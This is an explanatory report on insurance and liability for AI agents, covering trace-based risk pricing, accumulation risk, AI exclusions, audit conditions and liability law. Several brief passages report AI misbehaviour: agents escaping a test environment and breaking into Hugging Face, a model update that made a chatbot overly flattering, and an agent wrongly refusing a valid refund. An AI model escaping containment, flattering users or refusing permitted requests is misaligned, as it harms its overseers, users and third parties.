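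Much of this improvement comes from how the simulation works. For each task, it draws a hidden probability of failure and adds a little random noise to produce the ratings in the trace. The pricing method works back from the ratings to the probability. The "correct" price is the hidden probability multiplied by the average loss for that type of task, so it is an expected loss rather than an actual claim. The method never sees whether a task failed, as Xu and colleagues stress, but the simulation guarantees that traces reveal risk, which remains to be shown for real traces.

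The single price is also a weak baseline. In the simulation, the average claim is $501,000 for financial work and $4,100 for document work, so an insurer could avoid much of the error by setting prices according to the agent's purpose alone. The trace-based price appears to use the finished trace of the task it prices, but an insurer selling cover in advance would have only the traces of earlier tasks.

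Tests on real traces gave a weaker result. The researchers compared their score with whether the agent completed its task in 5,000 runs from SWE-smith, a collection of records from coding agents. The score rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls did so 68% of the time. This is the paper's only large comparison with outcomes that its own rules didn't produce, though completing a task isn't the same as avoiding an insurance claim.

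In a small test on customer-service tasks, the relation between score and failure could reverse, because some agents failed by doing too little when a policy stopped them from acting. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses a valid refund, its trace contains nothing irreversible and looks safe. Xu and colleagues therefore recalibrate the curve for each type of work, which requires a set of tasks with known results.

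Xu and colleagues also had experts check the rules' output on 300 coding traces. A second expert accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but the experts started from labels that were already filled in, which makes agreement easier. They fully endorsed the reasoning behind the estimated loss in only 53.7% of cases and partially endorsed it in the rest. These results suggest that the rules point in a sensible direction, but they don't show that the dollar amounts are right. The researchers acknowledge this, describing their results as evidence about which pricing policies work better and not as final insurance rates.

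Traces can also help prevent losses. A test on 1,000 real coding traces compared several rules for sending a task to a human before the agent takes a risky step. With trace-based reviews, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%, to about $3,100, and people reviewed 18.8% of tasks. A simple rule that flagged every dangerous type of tool sent 25.7% of tasks for review and reduced that loss only to about $5,000. Charging accurate premiums without any reviews did not change the loss, because a premium only moves it from the customer to the insurer.

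Nobody lost money in these 1,000 runs, so the reduction in losses is also a calculation. The rules assign each trace a loss, and the researchers assume that a review prevents a set share of it. A careless reviewer might prevent less. Auditors can still use the finding that selective review can match much heavier review, since they can check which actions trigger a review and how often reviewers reject an action.

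### Why pricing needs a defined job

Xu and colleagues also prove that traces can make pricing more accurate only if customers with the same product have different expected claims. Suppose half of them have expected claims of $5,000 and half $35,000. A single price of $20,000 is wrong by $15,000 for everyone, and information that separates the two groups removes that error. Xu and colleagues write Δ for the squared error that better information removes, which is $15,000 squared in this example.

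The insurer has to learn the difference from past tasks, and a small record can mislead it. The theorem gives a number of comparable past tasks after which the trace-based price is very likely to be better than the single one. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number is:

n = B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ²

B is the largest possible claim, R is the largest size of the measurements taken from a trace, and d is the number of separate measurements. An insurer that tracks four times as many measurements needs four times as many past tasks. If the largest possible claim doubles while the differences between customers stay the same, the insurer needs 16 times as many past tasks.

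An insurer has fewer things to measure when an agent has a defined role. The retailer's agent can look up an order or pay a refund, within a fixed number of steps, so an insurer can list everything worth measuring. An insurer can't make such a list for a general assistant that may browse, write code and send money. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can defensibly use an agent's traces to price its insurance only if the agent has a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. Auditors already need to know the agent's tasks and permissions to specify its operating envelope, so a precise scope statement is useful to the insurer too.

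The theorem shows that a large enough record is sufficient for trace-based pricing to win, but it doesn't prove that pricing a general agent is impossible. Xu and colleagues accept this and rest part of their case on contracts, arguing that without a defined role, customers can't tell which activities the premium covers. The theorem also assumes that past tasks are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. A fault in a shared model violates independence, and a new model version changes the distribution.

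### When one fault affects every customer

Insurance works because independent losses average out. In the worked example, the retailer's yearly claims average $20,000 with a standard deviation of about $10,000. For an insurer with 1,000 such customers, the average claim per customer has a standard deviation of only about $300, so next year's total is easy to predict.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents use the same foundation model, and that in any year there is a 2% chance of a fault in it that raises average claims to $220,000 per customer. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

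q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

Here q is the chance of the shared fault, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average claims with and without it. In this example the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × ($200,000)², which gives a standard deviation of $28,000. The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so with 100,000 customers instead of 1,000, the $28,000 would stay the same, while the $300 from independent losses would fall to about $30.

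The 1,000 retailers pay premiums of $37,500 each, or $37.5 million in total. Claims in a year with the fault come to $220 million. If the insurer holds the $182.5 million difference as capital and investors want 8% a year for it, the capital costs $14.6 million a year, or $14,600 per retailer. The chance of the fault also raises the expected claim from $20,000 to $24,000 per retailer. The accumulation loading would therefore have to be about 1.9, rather than the 1.5 that the insurer in the worked example used. A $50,000 limit on each customer's yearly claims would cut the capital cost to about $1,000 per retailer, but the retailers would bear most of the loss in a year with the fault.

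An audit of one agent can't supply the 2%. The auditor can record which model the agent uses and whether it can switch to another supplier's model. The insurer has to combine those records across its customers and estimate how often a shared fault occurs. Trout and colleagues list several possible causes, including an outage at a cloud company, an attack that works on most models and a court ruling that makes every deployer liable. A model update can also affect many customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many people found it too flattering.

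Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, because suppliers run several families of models and most developers keep a backup from another supplier. They expect the risk to grow quickly as companies depend more on a few suppliers and as agents deal more with one another. They want specialist firms to model AI catastrophes as they model hurricanes, estimating the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years.

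Simulations by Xu and colleagues show why good information about each agent isn't enough to set the price of insurance. They measured how often one period's premiums covered all its claims and administrative costs, without help from capital or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy). Under a pricing rule that charged too little for extreme losses, premiums covered these costs in 1.7% of simulated portfolios. Adding a charge of 0.3 times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases raised that share to 23.8%, and charging the full average raised it to 79.8%. But when agents worked without human review, the higher charge also cut the share of simulated tasks that were worth insuring for customers from 78.7% to 51.5%.

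### Discounts for good controls

Insurers in older fields have long charged less for safer customers, often on the basis of an inspection.

| Insurance | Discount | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Early cyber policies from AIG | 25% | Security that the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified |
| Recent cyber policies | Up to 25% | Controls such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups |
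| Malpractice cover for anaesthetists | 15% to 25% | Following recommended practice |
| Nuclear power plants | Up to about 40% | Good findings in engineering safety reports |

Woods and Wolff describe the AIG discount. Trout and colleagues, who give the other three, want AI insurers to offer discounts of similar size, and larger ones for stronger safeguards. For example, a design such as CaMeL, which separates instructions from untrusted data, would earn a larger discount than a filter that a creative attacker can get past.

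These discounts are weak evidence that inspections predict losses. AIG reportedly sold $100 million of early cyber insurance with a loss ratio of 11%. If it had given every customer 25% off and paid the same claims, its loss ratio would have been about 15%. AIG could therefore afford the discount even if certification made no difference to claims, and Sagalow called the original price a guess. According to Woods and Wolff, competition then ended most inspections because companies bought from the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest requirements.

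An AI insurer could check its discount within a few years. In the worked example, a 25% discount pays for itself if certified agents produce three claims a year instead of four. An insurer would need about 55 certified and 55 uncertified agents, each with a year of claims, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need more if claim rates varied much among agents in the same group.

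Nuclear insurers can't check their discounts against serious accidents in the same way. Suppose an ordinary reactor has a serious accident once in 400 years, the rate insurers estimated in the 1970s, and a well-run one has 40% fewer. Detecting that difference would take about 31,000 reactor-years in each group, or more than 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors split evenly between the groups. Smaller claims, such as damaged equipment, give some earlier evidence. Otherwise, the 40% figure, which Trout and colleagues take from Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), has to rest on engineers' judgement about what makes an accident likely.

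Nuclear insurers can also lose only a limited amount. Plant owners buy $500 million of private cover for harm outside the plant, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A wider pool under federal law brings the total to more than $16 billion. Even if a discount is too generous, the private insurers lose no more than $500 million on any one accident. A software cap on refunds limits an AI insurer's losses in a similar way, and the discount for it is easier to work out. If the retailer halves its daily cap, the insurer can recalculate the largest possible payout for fraud without estimating anything about the model.

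### Ranking risks and pricing them

An audit score can rank agents correctly by risk and still lead to the wrong price. Suppose tests predict two, four and eight claims a year for three agents, but the real numbers are 10, 20 and 40. The ranking is correct, but premiums based on the predictions would be a fifth of what they should be. In a milder case, a simulation by Xu and colleagues, the estimated chance of failure had a rank correlation of 0.948 with the true one, but the estimates were deliberately biased.

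Some proposed scores are meant only to rank AI systems by risk. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose charging higher premiums for agents with more "agency", which they define as fixed preferences, independent operation and persistence towards a goal. They would measure these traits from the model's internal activity. They say the approach still needs testing, and they have no data linking the scores to losses. Even if more persistent agents do cause more harm, insurers would need claims data to convert the scores into dollar amounts.

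A ranking is still useful to an insurer. If the insurer charges every retailer the same price, careful ones may decide they are overpaying and leave. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the insurer has to raise the price, which drives out more of the careful ones. Xu and colleagues simulated this spiral and found that the remaining customers were increasingly companies using agents for financial work. With a score that reliably separates careful retailers from the rest, the insurer can charge them less and keep them, even if the score is far off on how many claims each will make.

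The insurer could set its average premium from pooled claims and use audit scores only to adjust individual premiums around that average. With an average of $37,500, it might charge $30,000 to the half of its customers with better scores and $45,000 to the other half. If the scores are meaningless and everyone stays, the insurer still collects the right total, though some customers pay too much. But the customers paying $45,000 have a reason to move to a rival that ignores the scores. If they all leave, the remaining customers are of average risk but pay only $30,000 each, which covers the insurer's expected claims and accumulation loading but leaves no profit.

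## How do insurance contracts and courts treat a passed audit?

The wording of the retailer's policy determines which losses the insurer covers. A passed audit can help the retailer buy cover, but the insurer may write the audit's conditions into the contract and refuse a claim if the retailer breaks them. If an injured customer sues, the court decides for itself whether the retailer was careful enough, treating the audit certificate as one piece of evidence.

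### Policies on sale in late 2026

Affirmative coverage explicitly insures named AI risks. The best-known policy linked to an audit belongs to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with a live insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, certification involved more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, and ElevenLabs says the results enabled "leading insurers" to cover the actions of agents that its customers deploy. TBPN Digest describes the policy as covering financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false.

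Customers run more than three million voice agents on the ElevenLabs platform, so the audit included about one simulation for every 600 agents. The simulations can test safeguards all the agents share, but they give little evidence about the instructions one retailer wrote. An insurer can accept this if it caps its payout and expects good and bad configurations to average out. A retailer that uses one of these agents should ask whether the policy covers it directly or whether it could only sue ElevenLabs and hope that the insurer pays.

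AIUC arranges the cover, and the insurers behind it pay claims up to a limit. The policyholder pays the deductible and any losses that exceed the limit or that the policy excludes. Limits are still low. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Trout and colleagues also put the highest limit on the market in July 2026 at $50 million, and judge it 10 to 100 times too small for the largest deployments. If a leak of a retailer's customer database cost $50 million and its policy had a $5 million limit, the retailer would have to pay the other $45 million itself.

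Other insurers don't require a certificate. Testudo, which sells through Lloyd's of London, designed a policy for companies that use AI products from vendors. It covers customers' financial losses, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and data leaks. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Testudo planned to sell this policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Testudo also planned to turn away AI developers and vendors that customise foundation models. The policy would therefore suit a retailer that buys its refund agent, but not the vendor that built it.

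The insurer Cowbell will offer a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. It covers losses when an AI agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate or unsafe outputs, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Settling a claim that an agent exceeded its authority requires comparing its actions with a record of what the company had authorised. A precise scope statement from an audit could serve as that record. For example, if a retailer never wrote down that its agent may refund only the original card, it will struggle to prove that a refund to another card was unauthorised.

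### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Most insured AI risk still falls under older policies that do not mention AI, an arrangement called silent coverage. The broker Aon puts the share at more than 90%, according to Hindustan Times. Insurers have usually not charged for this risk, and they may be underestimating it. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

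Silent coverage also leaves the retailer unsure which policy applies. Suppose the refund agent reveals a customer's address to a stalker, who finds and injures her. The retailer might claim on its cyber policy for the leak, on its general liability policy for the injury, or on its errors and omissions policy, which covers faulty professional services. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, from the US law firm Fenwick, explains that coverage usually depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than the technology involved. The customer's lawyer could therefore determine which policy applies by how they word the complaint.

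An errors and omissions policy also generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the policyholder. The law firm Stewarts discusses this in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), using the case of OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A victim's cyber policy would normally cover such an attack whoever or whatever carried it out, but the company running the agent may have trouble claiming on its own policy if nobody there made an identifiable mistake.

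An audit report can identify that mistake, for example by showing that the company ignored a warning. But the same warning could give the insurer grounds to refuse to pay, because liability policies commonly exclude problems the company knew about when it bought the cover. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has similarly suggested that an insurer could sometimes use a safety issue reported internally under the developers' voluntary safety accord to deny cover to a company's directors and officers.

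Insurers have begun to exclude AI from older policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026.

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if generative AI is the source |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
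| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That definition covers both a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that sends money. The form makes no exception for tested or certified systems, so a retailer with an excellent audit loses the same cover as one that never tested its agent.

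Some insurers go further, such as W. R. Berkley, whose "absolute" exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Read literally, this could exclude a claim about an ordinary letter that an employee drafted with AI. Such exclusions have appeared mainly in policies for directors and officers, employment disputes and professional errors. Fenwick describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for now.

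An optional form has no effect until an insurer attaches it to a policy, and there are few public figures on how many insurers have done so. By July 2026, US regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms, according to Trout and colleagues. AIG and Chubb can use the ISO forms, though an AIG spokesman said the company adopts all standard forms automatically. Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but he sells cover to replace what they remove. ISO is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

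Brokers, who negotiate for the buyers of insurance, have objected to the exclusions. In an October 2026 letter to insurers, the head of insurance broking at Marsh, the largest broker, called them a "backward step" and said Marsh would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes a similar warning from the parent company's chief executive. Trout and colleagues accept exclusions as a healthy correction of underpriced risk, but say that affirmative coverage has to replace what they remove. The lead author works at AIUC, which sells such coverage.

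### Audit conditions as policy terms

An insurer that relies on an audit can guard against its findings going out of date by limiting cover to the certified agent and its approved uses, requiring the certificate to stay in force, or obliging the retailer to report material changes. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that cover and premiums will depend increasingly on permission controls, approval thresholds, monitoring and audit trails. The table shows how such terms could affect the retailer.

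| Event before the loss | Possible policy term | What the dispute would be about |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer misses a quarterly test and its certificate lapses | Cover applies only while the certificate is in force | Whether the lapse had anything to do with the loss |
| The supplier changes the model without changing its name | The retailer must report material changes | Whether the retailer knew, or should have known |
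| Staff in the retailer's shops start using the agent | Cover applies only to the certified use | Whether the harmful conversation took place in a shop or on the website |
| The retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $500 | The retailer must keep the audited limits | Whether the insurer still owes the first $200 of each refund |

Cyber insurers have already gone to court over whether policyholders had the security controls they claimed. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had said it used multi-factor authentication but had it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy. In 2015 Columbia Casualty sued to recover $4.1 million it had paid towards a settlement after a data breach at Cottage Health, a Californian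 hospital group. The policy excluded losses caused by a failure to keep up the security controls described in the application. The court dismissed the case without ruling on the exclusion, because the policy required the parties to try mediation first.

The Travelers dispute was about whether the policyholder's statement was true when it applied for insurance, and the Columbia dispute was about whether the policyholder kept its controls running. An audit should make disputes about the application less common, because an outsider has checked the facts. It may make disputes about later changes more common, because the audit file details what the retailer was supposed to keep the same.

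Whether a broken condition defeats a claim also depends on the law that governs the policy. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, cover is generally suspended while a policyholder is in breach of a warranty and resumes once the breach is put right. The insurer also can't rely on the breach of a term meant to reduce a particular risk if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have made the loss that occurred more likely. Suppose the retailer's certificate lapses in August, and in September an employee who has nothing to do with the agent emails the customer list to the wrong person. The overdue test could not have prevented that. If the agent leaks the list, the retailer would have to show that the missed test could not have caught the weakness, which would be hard. The parties to a business policy can sometimes contract out of the UK rules, and US states differ on whether the breach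 must have contributed to the loss.

A promise to keep the model unchanged is especially risky for the retailer. If its supplier changes models as often as the average endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the retailer would more likely than not break the promise within a year, perhaps without knowing. A fairer term would cover only changes that the retailer made, or learned about and failed to report. The retailer could support its case by pinning a model snapshot and keeping a daily record of its prompt, tools and settings.

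### Excluding faults in the upstream model

Insurers worry about accumulation risk because so many agents depend on a few suppliers' models. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream models, including outages, systemic defects and hallucinations. This would exclude much of what the retailer wants to insure, since false statements are one of the most likely ways for its agent to harm a customer. The ElevenLabs policy, by contrast, covers losses from hallucinations. An insurer could reconcile the two approaches by excluding faults that affect many customers at once and covering isolated errors.

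The exclusion is easy to write but hard to apply. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a heater is safe to use in a bathroom, and the customer gets an electric shock. The error could have arisen in several ways:

- The retailer's product database wrongly listed the heater as waterproof, and the model repeated the entry. The retailer made the mistake, so the exclusion would not apply.
- The database was right and the model contradicted it. The exclusion would probably apply.
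- The database lookup failed, and the prompt didn't tell the agent to hand such questions to an employee. The model invented the answer, but a better configuration would have prevented it.

All three could produce the same sentence in the chat transcript. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the full text the model received, including the database entry, along with the exact model version, its settings and the result of each tool call. The investigator can then send the same input to the same model 100 times. If the model gives the dangerous answer 40 times, the insurer has a good case that the model was at fault. If it never does, something else probably changed. Neither result settles the case of the failed lookup. For that, the policy has to specify whether an upstream fault must be the only cause of a loss or just one of its causes.

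An insurer that excludes losses caused by the model normally has to prove that the model caused the loss, so without logs it might have to pay. Insurers can make the retailer's log-keeping a condition of cover, and the retailer would then bear the loss if logs were missing. Trout and colleagues warn that without technical logs and controls, such exclusions only move the uncertainty from the policy into the claims process.

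Logs also help determine how many losses have occurred. Suppose the agent gives the same wrong advice to 300 customers, each of whom loses $5,000, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible for each loss. If each customer's loss counts separately, the insurer pays nothing. If all 300 count as one loss, it pays $1.49 million. Policies contain aggregation clauses to settle this, but the clauses rely on words such as "event" and "related", which courts have long found difficult. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether there had been one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify directly what makes several losses count as one, for example whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

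### What a certificate is worth in a negligence case

A person who sues for negligence must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under California's general rule, quoted in *SB 813* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), people are responsible for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill".

The US judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss, a defendant is negligent for skipping the precaution when B < P × L. The formula works best when P × L counts only the harm that the precaution would have prevented. Suppose the retailer expects four customer claims a year of $5,000 each, and having an employee check every answer about product safety would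 prevent three of them. Skipping the check is negligent under the formula if it would cost $8,000 a year, because it would prevent $15,000 in claims, but not if it would cost $40,000. Courts seldom do this calculation, and juries usually decide what a reasonable person would have done, but lawyers argue about the same quantities.

An audit supplies evidence for both sides of the formula. Its failure rates bear on P, and its recommendations show which precautions were available. A certificate shows that the retailer took the precautions the standard requires, but these may not include the one that would have prevented the injury, which is what the lawsuit is about. For example, flagging risky outputs for human review is optional in AIUC-1, so a certified retailer could lack the safeguard that the customer's lawyer says it should have had.

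Courts have long refused to treat an industry's usual practice as conclusive proof of reasonable care. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Similarly, complying with a voluntary standard is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more.

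Standards can gain legal force over time. Trout and colleagues describe how the electrical standards of Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that insurers founded in 1894, became part of building codes and court decisions. That took decades of visible results. AIUC-1 dates from 2025, and nobody has yet shown that agents certified under it cause fewer losses.

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking travel after a death in the family, that he could apply for a reduced fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$800. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline, which had no evidence to offer, had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. An audit of the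 chatbot's answers about fares, unlike an audit of its cybersecurity, would have given the airline evidence of such care.

The audit file can also strengthen the customer's case, especially if it records dangerous answers that the retailer never fixed. A company might therefore commission narrower audits or keep findings out of writing, which would make the audits less useful to everyone else.

### Legal protection for verified products

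Some legislators want to give verified products more legal protection than a court otherwise would. Under the proposal, which comes from the nonprofit Fathom, a state would license independent verification organisations, and AI companies could volunteer for their checks in return for some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

An early version of California's SB 813 would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise (summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). The legislature later deleted this presumption. Under the version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). This version doesn't mention passing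 the audit, so a company could presumably present one with poor results, though its opponent would then point to those results.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for verification organisations. An AIUC-1 certificate gets no special status unless the state identifies the standard. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They still have an incentive to be lenient, because they may want the same companies to hire them again.

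A much stronger proposal, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would require courts to presume that a defendant was not liable for an injury or property damage if a licensed organisation had verified the product against the risk that caused the harm. If the retailer's agent had passed verification only for data leaks, the presumption would not apply in the case of the customer with the heater.

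To overcome the presumption, the customer would have to prove that the company did something on a specific list and that this caused the injury. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, and failing to disclose newly identified risks or material changes, but not ordinary carelessness. The customer would need "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not". If the model supplier changed the model and the retailer never found out, the retailer would have had nothing to disclose, and the presumption would probably stand.

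The attraction is that companies would have a reason to volunteer for checks that no law requires. In supporting SB 813, Fathom argued that expert verifiers can keep up with technology better than fixed rules, and cited accounting standards and NIST's cybersecurity frameworks as successful precedents. Another precedent is an Ohio law that, since 2018, has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches, though they must prove in court that they followed it.

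The main objection is that a presumption moves the cost of audit failures to the people the product injures. It also gives the company less reason to be careful. In the retailer's case, checking product-safety answers costs $8,000 a year and prevents $15,000 in claims. If a presumption defeated 80% of those claims, the check would save the retailer only $3,000, and the retailer would stop paying for it unless the verifier insisted. The arrangement therefore works only if the verifier requires the right precautions, and companies would look for a verifier that required fewer.

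Ohio's bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. The attorney general would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if a product it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the verification was meant to prevent, though the verifier might get a chance to correct the problem. That rule may be too strict. Each year, a verifier with 1,000 products, each with a 0.1% annual chance of causing such harm, would have a 63% chance of facing revocation.

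In January 2026, opponents of SB 813 included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people. The industry group TechNet warned that companies could face conflicting definitions of best practice in different states (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

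Ohio is unlikely to pass its bill soon. In November 2026 the chair of a House committee handling AI bills said that none of the eight before it was ready for a vote (News 5 Cleveland, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*). Bills not passed by the end of the session this month will lapse. Virginia has only ordered a study of verification organisations, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to submit to review by such organisations. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the Act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

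New Jersey is considering the opposite approach. Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Landes reported in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that the bill had cleared one Assembly committee in October. Under the bill, a certificate proving reasonable care would be no defence to an injury claim, though the audit could still help the provider avoid injuries.

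### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, an injured person also doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive replaces rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

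The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer would have to rely on other law.

Cases about bad advice are less certain. The directive doesn't count information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not defective. A lawyer for the customer with the heater would argue that the agent is defective software, not a publication, and national courts will have to decide whether that is right.

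A certificate is not a defence under the directive. Courts consider mandatory safety requirements when they assess a product, and they presume a defect if it breaches a requirement meant to prevent the injury in question. But meeting a voluntary standard creates no presumption that the product is safe. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the audit file, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

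The directive's rules on updates matter most for a version freeze. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and was within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that can still update its refund agent therefore can't rely on the agent having been safe when it passed its audit.

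Suppose the vendor freezes the agent after an audit in January 2027. In June it learns that the agent sometimes gives dangerous advice about heaters. It has a corrected version ready but waits six weeks for a full re-audit, and a customer is hurt in the fourth week. The customer could argue that the agent was defective because it lacked a necessary safety update, and the vendor's wish to keep its certificate valid would not excuse the delay. If the vendor had released the correction and the retailer had declined to install it, the vendor would have a much better defence, and the retailer might be liable for that decision under national negligence law.

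A freeze becomes dangerous when it keeps a known hazard in place, although the directive doesn't itself require updates and a freeze alone doesn't make a product defective. A vendor whose insurance depends on an unchanged agent could then have to choose between breaking a policy condition and leaving customers exposed. The insurer and the vendor can avoid this by agreeing in advance that urgent safety corrections don't affect cover, provided the vendor reports them promptly and has the affected behaviour retested within a set number of days.
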